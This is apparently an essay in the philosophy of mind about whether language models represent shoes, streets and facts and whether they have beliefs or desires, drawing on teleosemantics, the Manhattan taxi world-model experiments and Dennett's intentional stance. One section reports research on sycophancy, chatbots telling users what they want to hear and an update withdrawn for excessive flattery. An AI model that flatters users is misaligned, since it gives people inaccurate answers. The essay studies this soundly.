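Here θ stands for all the weights, T for the number of tokens in the training text, and xₜ for the token in position t. The expression p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. The sum Σₜ runs over every position from 1 to T, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a review contains the words "a roomy toe box". If the model assigns "box" a probability of 0.5 after "a roomy toe", that token adds about 0.69 to the sum before averaging. At a probability of 0.05, it adds about 3.0. The loss is the same whether or not the shoe has a roomy toe box.

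Training on human feedback uses a reward model, the second network that imitates people's judgments, to give each answer a score. Engineers adjust the chatbot's weights to make a quantity such as this one as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

In this formula, x is a user's request, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x is π_θ(y | x), and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model at the start of this stage. E is the average over many requests and the current model's answers to them. The engineers choose the positive number β, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without a penalty, the model might drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. If β is 0.1 and an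 answer that scores 2.0 has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is about 0.3 and the net value is about 1.7.

Neither formula contains a term for shoes, feet or bridges, but a network may still learn to track them. Natural selection depends only on survival and reproduction, yet it has produced frogs with brain states that respond to flies. Training likewise strengthens any internal pattern that improves the score, whatever that pattern tracks.

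Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a pretrained model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first use a representation of the correct capital cities and then adjust its answer to produce a likely mistake. Its task would be to produce probable text, but one of its internal states would track the real capitals. Another model might do the same task using only associations between the names of countries and cities. The engineers' objective does not determine which method a network learns.

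### Probable answers and true answers

To show how the two kinds of training differ, Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people still write "Warsaw". A model trained before the change answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer is an error if the model's task is to name the capital, but correct if its task is to predict what people write.

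Williams argues that pretraining gives a model only the task of prediction. True sentences are often probable, but pretraining would reinforce a false sentence just as strongly if people usually wrote it. When training uses people's ratings of honesty or accuracy, an answer can get a lower rating because it is false. Its falsity then helps to explain why the model's dispositions changed, which is what teleosemantics requires.

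Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by doing so, such as making true statements. They think that feedback for truthfulness can give a model such an ultimate function. The model need not be reliable to have one. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, yet their alarm states still represent predators. A chatbot that often gets prices wrong could likewise have states whose function is to represent prices.

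In their 2026 summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best examples are models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game and develop internal states that track the board. The rules closely connect moves to the state of the board, whereas people can write about a shoe's fit without having worn it.

Pretraining could give a model content about words even if it gives the model none about shoes. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that assigns each word an embedding, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears. Mallory argues that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for signs that both describe a situation and direct a response. A monkey's alarm call, for example, both reports a leopard and sends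 the listeners up a tree. According to Mallory, an embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears. The embedding for "roomy" would therefore be about the word's neighbours, such as "toe" and "fit", and not about the space inside a shoe.

The causal condition is also open to dispute. A frog's brain state responds to a fly in front of it, while a text-trained model's states respond to words written by people who once dealt with shoes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, calls the model's connection to shoes "inherited ancestry" and contrasts it with the direct coupling that teleosemantics describes in nature. The contrast is real, but most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are connected to it just as indirectly. A stronger objection is that pretraining includes no check of the writers' words against the shoes.

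### What is a "wide shoe" state for?

Suppose researchers find an internal state, W, that is active whenever a chatbot recommends a shoe as suitable for wide feet. Training might have preserved W because it helped predict text, because it led to answers that raters liked, or because it matched how shoes fit. Two cases in which W is active show how these possibilities differ. In one, a manufacturer has made a popular shoe narrower, but reviewers still call it roomy. In the other, a user insists that a shoe with a reputation for being narrow is roomy, and the chatbot agrees.

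| Why training preserved W | W is in error when | The shoe that became narrower | The insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helped to predict text | words such as "roomy" are unlikely to come next | No error | Error, unless agreement is the likely continuation |
| It helped to please raters | raters would not prefer the resulting answer | No error if raters trust the reviews | No error if raters prefer agreement |
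| It matched the fit of shoes | the shoe does not suit wide feet | Error | Error |

A chatbot that agrees with an insistent user shows sycophancy, the tendency to give people the answer they want instead of an accurate one. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes this as accurately tracking the wrong target. Raters' approval is a fact about the world, just as the width of a shoe is, and feedback can train a model to track it very well.

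There is good evidence that training can make chatbots sycophantic. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When people compared answers, they were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

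These findings count against the assumption that human feedback always selects for truth, and they are what one would expect if some internal states have the function of pleasing raters. But a rater who checks the facts may approve of an answer because it is accurate, so the function that feedback gives a state depends partly on what the raters could check. A rater can compare "$89" with a merchant's page, but she can't try on the shoe and will probably judge "roomy" by the reviews. Feedback could therefore give a price state the function of tracking prices, while W might have only the function of tracking what reviewers say or what sounds plausible. If the raters were runners who had worn the shoes, there would be a much stronger case that W has the function of tracking fit.

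A sycophantic answer does not by itself show that W is wrong. W might correctly stay inactive for the narrow shoe while other states lead the chatbot to agree with the user. To find out, researchers would have to measure W directly and vary the user's opinion independently of the shoe.

### Shoes that change after training

Suppose W does have the function of tracking fit. If a manufacturer makes a shoe narrower after training ends, W will misrepresent the new version, and nothing about the new shoe can alter the weights. Reynolds distinguishes having content from having what he calls corrective control. A system has corrective control when information about a new mismatch can reach it and lead it to correct its output. The check for mismatches must also be sufficiently independent of the original source of error.

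Asking the chatbot the same question ten times and taking the majority answer would do little good, because all ten answers may rest on the same old reviews. A catalogue with current measurements would help if the chatbot used it. It would also help if a shopper replied that she had tried the new version and found it tight, but the correction would normally last only for that conversation, so the next shopper could get the old answer again.

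Training can also preserve the effects of corrections that people made long ago. If runners corrected one another's mistakes about a shoe, a model may have learned from the improved descriptions. Reynolds warns that text can carry the effects of other pressures just as well. A model trained on propaganda would learn wording that writers had revised for persuasiveness rather than accuracy. Advertising copy about shoes presents a similar problem.

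Reynolds doesn't claim that a state needs corrective control to have content, and the frog seems to be a counterexample to that claim. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets can't discover its mistake, but on the teleosemantic account its brain state still misrepresents the pellets. Corrective control matters more for whether a shopper should rely on an answer than for whether the answer is about a shoe.

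### Do the raters supply the content?

Raters understand English, know what shoes are and follow a company's written instructions. If their judgments set the standard for W, its content may derive from their minds, as a road sign's content derives from an engineer's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a naturalistic theory of original intentionality needs a form of selection that does not itself depend on intentional states. Otherwise, the theory would assume what it is meant to explain. Unlike natural selection, selection by raters does not appear to meet this requirement.

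In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak raises the same difficulty by comparing a language model to an automatic controller, such as one that regulates an oven. People adjust the controller until they judge that it works properly. Kryszak asks why a more complicated system that people adjust less predictably should be any different.

One answer is that people can cause a state to have content without assigning that content. A trainer rewards a guide dog for stopping at kerbs, and the dog develops a brain state that responds to them. The trainer may know nothing about that state, and it doesn't depend on her interpretation to represent kerbs. The people who rate a chatbot's answers are equally ignorant of its internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise argue that depending on people to acquire content is different from having content only because someone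 interprets it that way.

The guide dog example shows that selection by a person doesn't always produce derived content, but the dog is an imperfect comparison for a language model because it could already see before training and it wanted the reward. A language model starts with no perceptions or needs, so every standard its answers have to meet comes from people's writing, judgments or choice of test.

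Engineers can do some training without raters, for example by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests or walking routes that end at the station, though somebody still has to choose the test. Pretraining does not need raters either, but if Williams is right, the model's only task in pretraining is to produce probable text. The case for content about shoes would then be weakest for the training that depends least on human judgment and strongest for training by people who already have thoughts about shoes.

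*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) accepts the human contribution and builds a theory on it, in which a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is what it contributes to that. For example, the ancient Romans made concrete to last in seawater, and minerals in the concrete formed tiny plate-like structures that resisted fracture. According to the theory, forming these structures was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about it. Similarly, W could have the function of tracking fit because this helps a shopping chatbot do its job, even if no engineer knows that W exists.

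On that theory, W has a content that nobody assigned, but the content is still derived because it depends on human purposes. On Shea's theory, the content comes from the learning process, and the case for calling it original is stronger. Dennett would reject the contrast with people, because he used the example of a vending machine to argue that human intentionality is derived too.

### Flies, food and roomy shoes

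A history of selection may fit more than one content. The frog's ancestors caught things that were small and dark, but those things were also flies and nutritious. Shea replies that only properties that explain why the behaviour survived can determine content. Being small and dark did not nourish any frog, so that property is ruled out. It is harder to choose between "fly" and "nutritious object", because the flies helped the frogs by being nutritious.

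W presents the same difficulty. In the training data, shoes that suited wide feet were mostly shoes that reviewers called roomy and merchants sold in wide sizes. Williams proposes separating such possibilities with cases where the facts and the usual word associations differ. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could alter a model's internal states to match the real capitals more closely, then to match the word associations more closely, and see which change helped more. For a purely pretrained model, "helped" would mean more accurate predictions, while for a model trained on feedback for truthfulness it would mean more true answers. A test of W would use shoes whose reputation differs from their measured width.

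Millikan's distinction between producers and consumers does not settle what W represents, because W has more than one possible consumer. Later layers of the network use W to select words, which favours the view that W represents something about words, as in Mallory's account of embeddings. The shopper then uses those words to choose a shoe, which favours the view that W represents something about fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly "alien", meaning they need not match any human concept. W might represent some mixture of width, softness and popularity that was useful in training but has no English word.

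This uncertainty is a good reason not to translate W confidently as "suits wide feet", but a much weaker reason to deny that W represents anything. The content of the frog's state is similarly uncertain, and many philosophers still regard that state as a representation.

### A model with no history

If the right history is necessary for content, W would represent nothing in Wheeler's accidental model, which has the same weights as a trained one. Yet the accidental model would recommend the same shoes and, as far as anyone could tell by examining its workings, for the same reasons. Davidson's swamp duplicate raises the same problem for people. An ordinary copy of a trained model, loaded onto another server, does not raise this problem because it has its weights as a result of the original training.

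Many teleosemanticists accept that perfect duplicates can differ in what their states refer to. Landau and Keren explain that Shea makes this easier to accept by allowing a swamp duplicate, a copy formed by chance, to acquire content once it starts to learn from feedback. A human duplicate would start learning almost at once. But a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so a chance duplicate of a chatbot could advise shoppers for years without acquiring content in this way.

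A chatbot might still learn within a conversation. If a user gives it a few examples of a task, it can often do the next one correctly without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as real learning and cite research that found it functionally equivalent to a form of training. Any content that depended on this learning would disappear when the conversation ended, and the chatbot could acquire a different content in the next one.

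Other theories avoid the problem by not requiring a history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* proposes that thoughts have content if it makes sense to explain them as optimised to match the world, even if no optimisation took place. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* would give the accidental model's states functions as soon as a shop used the model. The theory's defence is that researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to know what those states contribute to its present tasks, whatever happened in training.

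*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for a state R to represent a feature z, and none of them requires a history. R must carry information about z, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable robust behaviour related to z, and R must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman measures information as I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H(R) is the uncertainty about R and H(R | z) is the uncertainty left once z is known. If W's activity were unrelated to shoe width, I(R, z) would be zero.

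Yetman also rejects the idea that representation has to explain success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost as reliably as another person finds the way, but both have a map. This is a fair objection to any theory that requires a representation to lead to success every time it is used. But teleosemantics requires only past success, and the map has a correct orientation because its makers intended people to use it in a certain way.

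A model that arose by accident has neither past success nor a maker. If its internal state W became active for a narrow shoe that reviewers called roomy, W might be misrepresenting the shoe's width or correctly representing its reputation. W could meet Yetman's conditions for both properties, since it would carry information about each. Users' intentions could settle which property W represents, but its content would then be derived.

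## Does a model that gives correct directions represent the streets?

The "wide shoe" state W was imaginary, but researchers have looked for real internal states like it. Such states are easier to look for with streets than with shoes, because a street map determines exactly which moves are possible. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained small language models only on routes through Manhattan and tested whether the models had learned the street map.

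### Learning Manhattan from turns

The researchers turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north-east, east". The models received no map, street names or English sentences.

Vafa and colleagues trained three models, each on a different set of routes generated by a program. The first set contained the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi journeys from 2014. The second contained the shortest routes after the program had randomly lengthened the streets to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, which took any legal turn at each corner.

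The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all the next turns they predicted were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity. It was right in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network.

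Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping disks until the grid is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that chose them at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it contained no information about the board.

They therefore devised a compression test. A taxi can reach a corner by going two blocks north and one east, or one east and two north. If it has the same destination either way, the same continuations are possible from there. Call the two routes s₁ and s₂. The researchers drew 30 continuations from the model after s₁, using only turns to which it gave a probability above 0.01. The model passed if it also gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 0.01 after s₂:

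m(xⱼ | s₂, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) > 0.01 for every turn xⱼ

A model with a perfect map would score 1. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. A companion test measured whether the models distinguished different corners. The random-walk model was nearly perfect on this test, and the shortest-path model again did badly.

The researchers then drew the street map that each model's routes implied. These maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The researchers also tested how the models handled detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's turn with another legal one, chosen either at random or because the model ranked it lowest. A route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

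| Training routes | Replacement turn | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The models probably differ because shortest routes never include a taxi going the wrong way and recovering, while random walks approach each corner from every side, often after pointless loops. The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model and had about 40 times as much training text, but this is probably not the main explanation. The model trained on routes with imitation traffic was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, yet it also failed almost every time when the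 researchers changed a tenth of its turns.

These were small models trained only on routes. The study's tests of large chatbots used seating puzzles, not maps. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. The study doesn't cover chatbots that call a mapping service.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Several of the same researchers later studied what a model relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, which it predicted almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the force of gravity. Its answers for five samples of solar systems implied five different laws of gravity, none of them Newton's.

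A simpler experiment used a marker that moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The researchers gave each position an arbitrary label, trained the model on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and checked whether it gave new sequences the same label when they ended at the same position. The transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. It scored 0.70 on the board game Othello, no better than a transformer with no earlier training.

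The models tended to group positions that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the Othello board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the right next moves. Similarly, a taxi model might have a state for "north and west are open here" without having one for a particular corner.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk taxi model and found a very accurate map. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, the pattern revealed the taxi's presence at least 90 per cent of the time.

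They also showed that the model uses the patterns. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the pattern for its real corner and added the pattern for another corner, from which a different move would reach the destination. The model chose that move in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random corner's pattern and none when they changed nothing.

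To look for streets in the model, the researchers activated the pattern for one corner, gave the model a move and recorded which other pattern grew most. For 77 per cent of streets, that was the pattern for the correct next corner. They also found a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent, although over 99 per cent of the moves were still legal.

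The model makes mistakes because it loses track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of corners as overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current corner weakens, and another corner's pattern can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other corner but impossible where the taxi is. The redrawn maps relied on trips whose shortest route was typically 32 moves, whereas the typical training trip was 9 moves.

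The compression test had a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 on which it failed the test. It made its errors later, during the long continuations. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal for the correct corner, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

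This overturns the 2024 conclusion about the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues had considered whether a model with a good map could produce their strange drawings by making a few mistakes. They added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, and got a drawing much closer to Manhattan than the model's. But a model that has lost track of its location does not make random errors, since its turns may fit another part of the city.

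The 2024 conclusion still looks right about the shortest-path model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of its intersections, and a probe for its streets was right 24 per cent of the time. The earlier probe's success rate of over 90 per cent is not comparable, because it counted moments during rides rather than intersections. The model did have a working compass, but there was little sign of a street map inside it. It had still found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time, so correct directions alone are poor evidence that a model represents the streets.

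Training methods matter as well as training data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained on the shortest routes get better compression scores if they learn to predict several turns at once.

### Places in ordinary language models

A general-purpose language model learns about Manhattan from guidebooks, news and restaurant reviews. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2, a 2023 model, and trained probes to predict each place's coordinates from the model's internal activity. Researchers score such predictions by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average location.

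A place name can suggest where the place is. Someone who had never seen a map of the United States might still guess that a town called "San" something is in the south-west. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well the spelling of names alone predicts location. For places around the world and across the United States, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the probes' scores. The probes still captured 63 to 77 per cent of what spelling left unexplained, so the model contained geographical information beyond the names.

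The result for New York City was much weaker, with an R² of only about 0.22 for the smaller Llama-2 model. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the published scores could reflect either a map of the city or clues in the names. Probes trained on some boroughs did only slightly better than chance on the others. A model may therefore represent roughly where Lisbon is relative to Leeds without having a map that could be used to direct a walker in New York.

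Later studies have found more spatial information in language models, but not a street map. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used language models trained to locate places from descriptions and found that the information about location became more precise in later layers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested models on spatial reasoning, and its probes reached an R² of up to 0.40. Replacing activity in the middle layers shifted the models' answers towards a different path, so the models were using the information. But different spatial tasks relied on largely separate representations, which had only a weak influence on the final decision.

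These results cannot settle whether the leading chatbots represent the streets, because Llama-2 is far weaker than those chatbots and outside researchers cannot probe a model whose developer keeps its weights private. The taxi experiments show that training on routes can produce a usable street map, but nobody yet knows whether training on ordinary text has produced one for any particular city.

### From a matching pattern to a street

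An internal pattern can match the streets without being about them. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to line up with something in her surroundings. The colours would not represent it, because nothing in her brain responds to them.

The taxi model is a more realistic example. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of corners from the random-walk model's activity with an R² of 0.99, but even a network with random weights gave an R² of about 0.5. They showed that the trained model uses the corner patterns and the compass, but not that it uses the coordinates. So there is much stronger evidence that the model represents which corner the taxi is at than that it represents the corner's latitude and longitude.

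Some evidence suggests that models trained on ordinary text also use their internal representations. Williams describes experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who isolated the change in a model's activity that leads it from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they made the same change while the model was processing "China", it produced "Beijing". The change had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this mechanism only partly explains the model's answers.

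Knowing that a model uses a pattern doesn't settle what the pattern represents. Williams asks which match explains the system's success, and the taxi model raises the same difficulty as Poland's change of capital. If New York made a street one-way after training ended, the model's old prediction would still match its training routes but no longer match Manhattan. Its patterns might therefore represent the graph that produced those routes rather than the city.

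But that graph was a map of Manhattan. A student who learned about Manhattan from an out-of-date atlas would have false beliefs about the city, not true beliefs about the atlas. The comparison is imperfect because the student wants to know about the city. Still, there is a good case that the patterns concern Manhattan indirectly, through a map that people made of it. As with the two towns that share a street plan, the network's internal structure could not determine whether it represents Manhattan or an invented city with an identical graph, but the origin of its training data might.

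### Can a look inside show what a model is thinking about?

Cappelen and Dever believe that chatbots have thoughts, but they doubt that examining a network can reveal them. They argue that finding an internal mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state.

To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with the rules of grammar. She usually talks using shortcuts, such as adapting remembered sentences, and the module only occasionally checks and corrects the shortcuts. They think she is still following the rules, even though someone who examined her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. Other people could also do the correcting, and then the rules would not have to be in her head at all. By the same argument, a chatbot might be reasoning about a route even if researchers could find no such reasoning inside it.

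Cappelen and Dever argue that resemblance is not sufficient for representation by considering how researchers label what they find. Suppose researchers generate the image that most strongly activates part of a network, see that it resembles a dog's snout and call that part a snout detector. The image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers decided that it showed a snout. Cappelen and Dever also imagine that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. This would be a remarkable discovery, but it would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

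The best reply is that researchers can test a label by changing the pattern it describes. There is no reason to expect that altering the Argentina-shaped pattern would make the thinker start making mistakes about Buenos Aires. But when Beckmann and colleagues replaced one corner's pattern with another's, the model took the turn that was right for the new corner. The label "this corner" predicted the effect of the change for thousands of corners. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly recommends turning philosophers' criteria for content into experimental tests, as Jacqueline Harding did in 2023 for information, use and misrepresentation.

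This reply still leaves a need for philosophy, since no experiment on the network alone could show whether its patterns are about Manhattan or an identical invented city. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that experimental findings, combined with philosophical argument, might establish content, and this is a reasonable description of the taxi case.

Their argument about necessity is sound, but it concerns thinking, not representation. A chatbot might count as thinking about a route because of how people train and correct it, and still contain nothing that represents the streets. Researchers do have to look inside it to find out whether it represents them.

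### A false map or no map?

In the seventeenth century, many European mapmakers drew California as an island. Their maps were false, but they were still maps of California, whereas a sheet of random scribbles does not represent any place, even falsely. The strange drawings of Manhattan raise the question of whether a model that gives bad directions misrepresents the streets, like those maps, or does not represent them at all, like the scribbles.

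A representation can be badly wrong and still be useful. Yetman describes a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. On Williams's account, the map differs from scribbles because the driver's success depends on the parts that match the city. The mapmaker's intention would also make it a map of Toronto, but no one intended a network's activity to depict anything.

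For the random-walk model, the drawing was distorted but the internal map was not. The model's mistakes are mostly about the taxi's position, and some are clear misrepresentations. In about a quarter of its illegal moves, the pattern for the wrong corner was the most active, and the move often made sense for that corner. A walker with a good map makes the same kind of mistake when she thinks she is one street further north than she is.

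Another 29 per cent of the illegal moves were more like breakdowns, because the signal for the true corner had become so weak, and the interference so widespread, that removing the most active wrong pattern helped much less. It would be misleading to say that the model then represented the taxi as being at a particular wrong corner.

The shortest-path model has too few reliable patterns for corners and streets to count as having a false map of Manhattan as a whole, but its compass represents the direction of the destination. After a detour, it resembles a walker who knows that the station is somewhere to the north but not which streets lead there.

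## Does a chatbot that serves its user believe or want anything?

A traveller wants to reach the station by five. She asks a route planner for the way, and it looks for the route with the shortest estimated travel time. For each route R, it adds up the estimated times t(e) for the stretches of street e that make up the route, and then returns the route with the smallest total:

T(R) = Σ t(e)

The traveller and the planner both seem to be aiming at a quick arrival, but they succeed under different conditions. If a bridge has closed and the database still lists it as open, the planner may find the route with the smallest estimated time, and so meet its objective, while she misses her train. Her desire is about getting to the station, whereas the planner's objective is about a sum of estimates. They also respond differently to news. If she hears that the train doesn't leave until half past five,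 she may stop for coffee, but the planner would still minimise time. If every street is closed, she may phone a friend who has a boat, while the planner would report that it had found no route.

A chatbot is far more flexible than this planner. If it is told about the later train, it might suggest the coffee without being asked. Whether this means it believes or wants anything depends on what beliefs and desires are.

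### Shopping lists and three accounts of desire

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list won't fix it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs are like the notes, because a belief that doesn't match the world should change. Desires are like the list, because a person with an unsatisfied desire tries to change the world. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

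The "$89" in a shoe recommendation has the same direction of fit as the detective's notes. If the merchant charges $109, the number on the screen should change. The shopper's request for a shoe under $150 has the opposite direction of fit, but it expresses her desire, not the chatbot's. It is less clear that the chatbot has anything of its own that works like a shopping list.

On one account, a person who desires something is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. On a second, they are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. A third links desire to goodness, so someone who wants to catch a train is disposed to see catching it as good, or to notice reasons for catching it. These accounts give different results for three things that people might call a chatbot's goals.

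| Account of desire | A written objective | A learned disposition | An instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | A desire only if the system acts on it | A desire if it produces suitable actions in varied circumstances | Can produce a temporary desire |
| Link to pleasure | Not a desire | A desire only if the system can feel pleasure, or something that does the same work | The same |
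| Link to seeming good | Not a desire, though its writers thought the result good | A desire if the system treats the result as worth bringing about | Can produce a desire if the system treats it as a reason |

A route planner acts on its written objective, so on the first account it has a very simple desire. But engineers use a language model's training formulas to adjust the model, and the finished chatbot doesn't use them. If the chatbot wants anything, it is because of the dispositions that training produced.

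An instruction can change what a chatbot does without giving it the desire the user expresses. A taxi driver whose passenger says "the station by five, please" will try to get her there, but he may want only the fare. A chatbot given the same instruction might be generally disposed to do what users ask without separately wanting this traveller to catch her train.

### Dennett's intentional stance

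Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs and desires to a system without first finding them inside it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics, for example to predict where a dropped phone will land. From the design stance, she assumes that a device will do what its makers built it to do, so she predicts that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, she works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, she predicts that a thirsty animal that can see a pond will probably walk towards it.

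In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. These beliefs are real patterns in its behaviour and need not be separate items stored inside it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls such theories "shallow" and contrasts them with "deep" theories, which identify beliefs and desires with internal states that cause behaviour. A deep theorist would want to find something like the taxi model's internal patterns for street corners before saying that a chatbot believes the station is north of the river.

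Dennett added two restrictions. An observer should adopt the intentional stance only if it predicts things that the other stances can't in practice, and should attribute beliefs only as detailed as the predictions need. A thermostat can't distinguish rooms from boilers or fish tanks, so it does not believe that the room is too hot. At most it believes that something is too something. The route planner hardly qualifies for the intentional stance, because anyone who knows that it returns the shortest estimated route can predict its answers from the design stance.

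Chatbots are different, as Frankish showed with ChatGPT. When he asked it about the novelist Balzac, it replied that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where someone called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. ChatGPT's answers were all consistent. Someone who assumed that it believed Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted them, but someone who knew only that engineers built it to give sensible replies could not. In another trial it said Paris, and Frankish accepts that some answers are too incoherent to interpret this way, but he still concludes that chatbots have a great many beliefs.

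Frankish does not think chatbots have many desires. Someone who takes the intentional stance attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no need to eat, reproduce or win anyone's cooperation. It would gain nothing by informing or warning anybody. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, whose moves people can predict by supposing that it wants only to play chess. He argues that a chatbot wants only to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and has to give an informative, truthful, relevant and clear reply. He calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires. On this account, a chatbot that recommends a shoe is making a move in the game rather than advising the shopper, though she may well act on the recommendation.

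This is a plausible account of a chatbot that just talks. But Dennett's test is how well attributing beliefs and desires lets us predict behavior, so we would have to be able to predict what chatbots do from the desire to play the chat game about as well as from a longer list of desires. That is doubtful if two chatbots that play the game equally well regularly recommend different things.

### The Hog Argument

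Cappelen and Dever reach a much stronger conclusion without relying on Dennett's theory or any other theory of mind. They begin with what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it what the capital of France is, it tells her Paris.

The rest of Cappelen and Dever's Hog Argument links one mental feature to another. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering a question is an action. Actions involve intentions, and anything with an intention has the goal of carrying it out. A system that selects answers and actions to suit its goals is reasoning. Cappelen and Dever claim only that these links are reasonable inferences in the absence of strong evidence to the contrary, not that they hold by definition. On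 their view, if a chatbot answers "How do I walk to the station?", people should conclude that it knows the way, intends to tell the user and has the goal of doing so.

Cappelen and Dever use a technique they call bootstrapping to answer an objection about desire. A sceptic might object that chatbots can't have beliefs because they have no desires, and nothing can have one without the other. Cappelen and Dever reply that if beliefs and desires do require each other, the evidence that chatbots have beliefs is also evidence that they have desires.

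The same technique provides one of three replies to the objection that nothing can want anything unless it can feel pleasure. The first is that people often have desires without pleasure. Dever, for example, wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having run it. The second is that pleasure may matter to desire only because it moves people to act, and something else could do that in a machine. The third is that a sceptic who is not satisfied by either reply should conclude that chatbots do feel pleasure.

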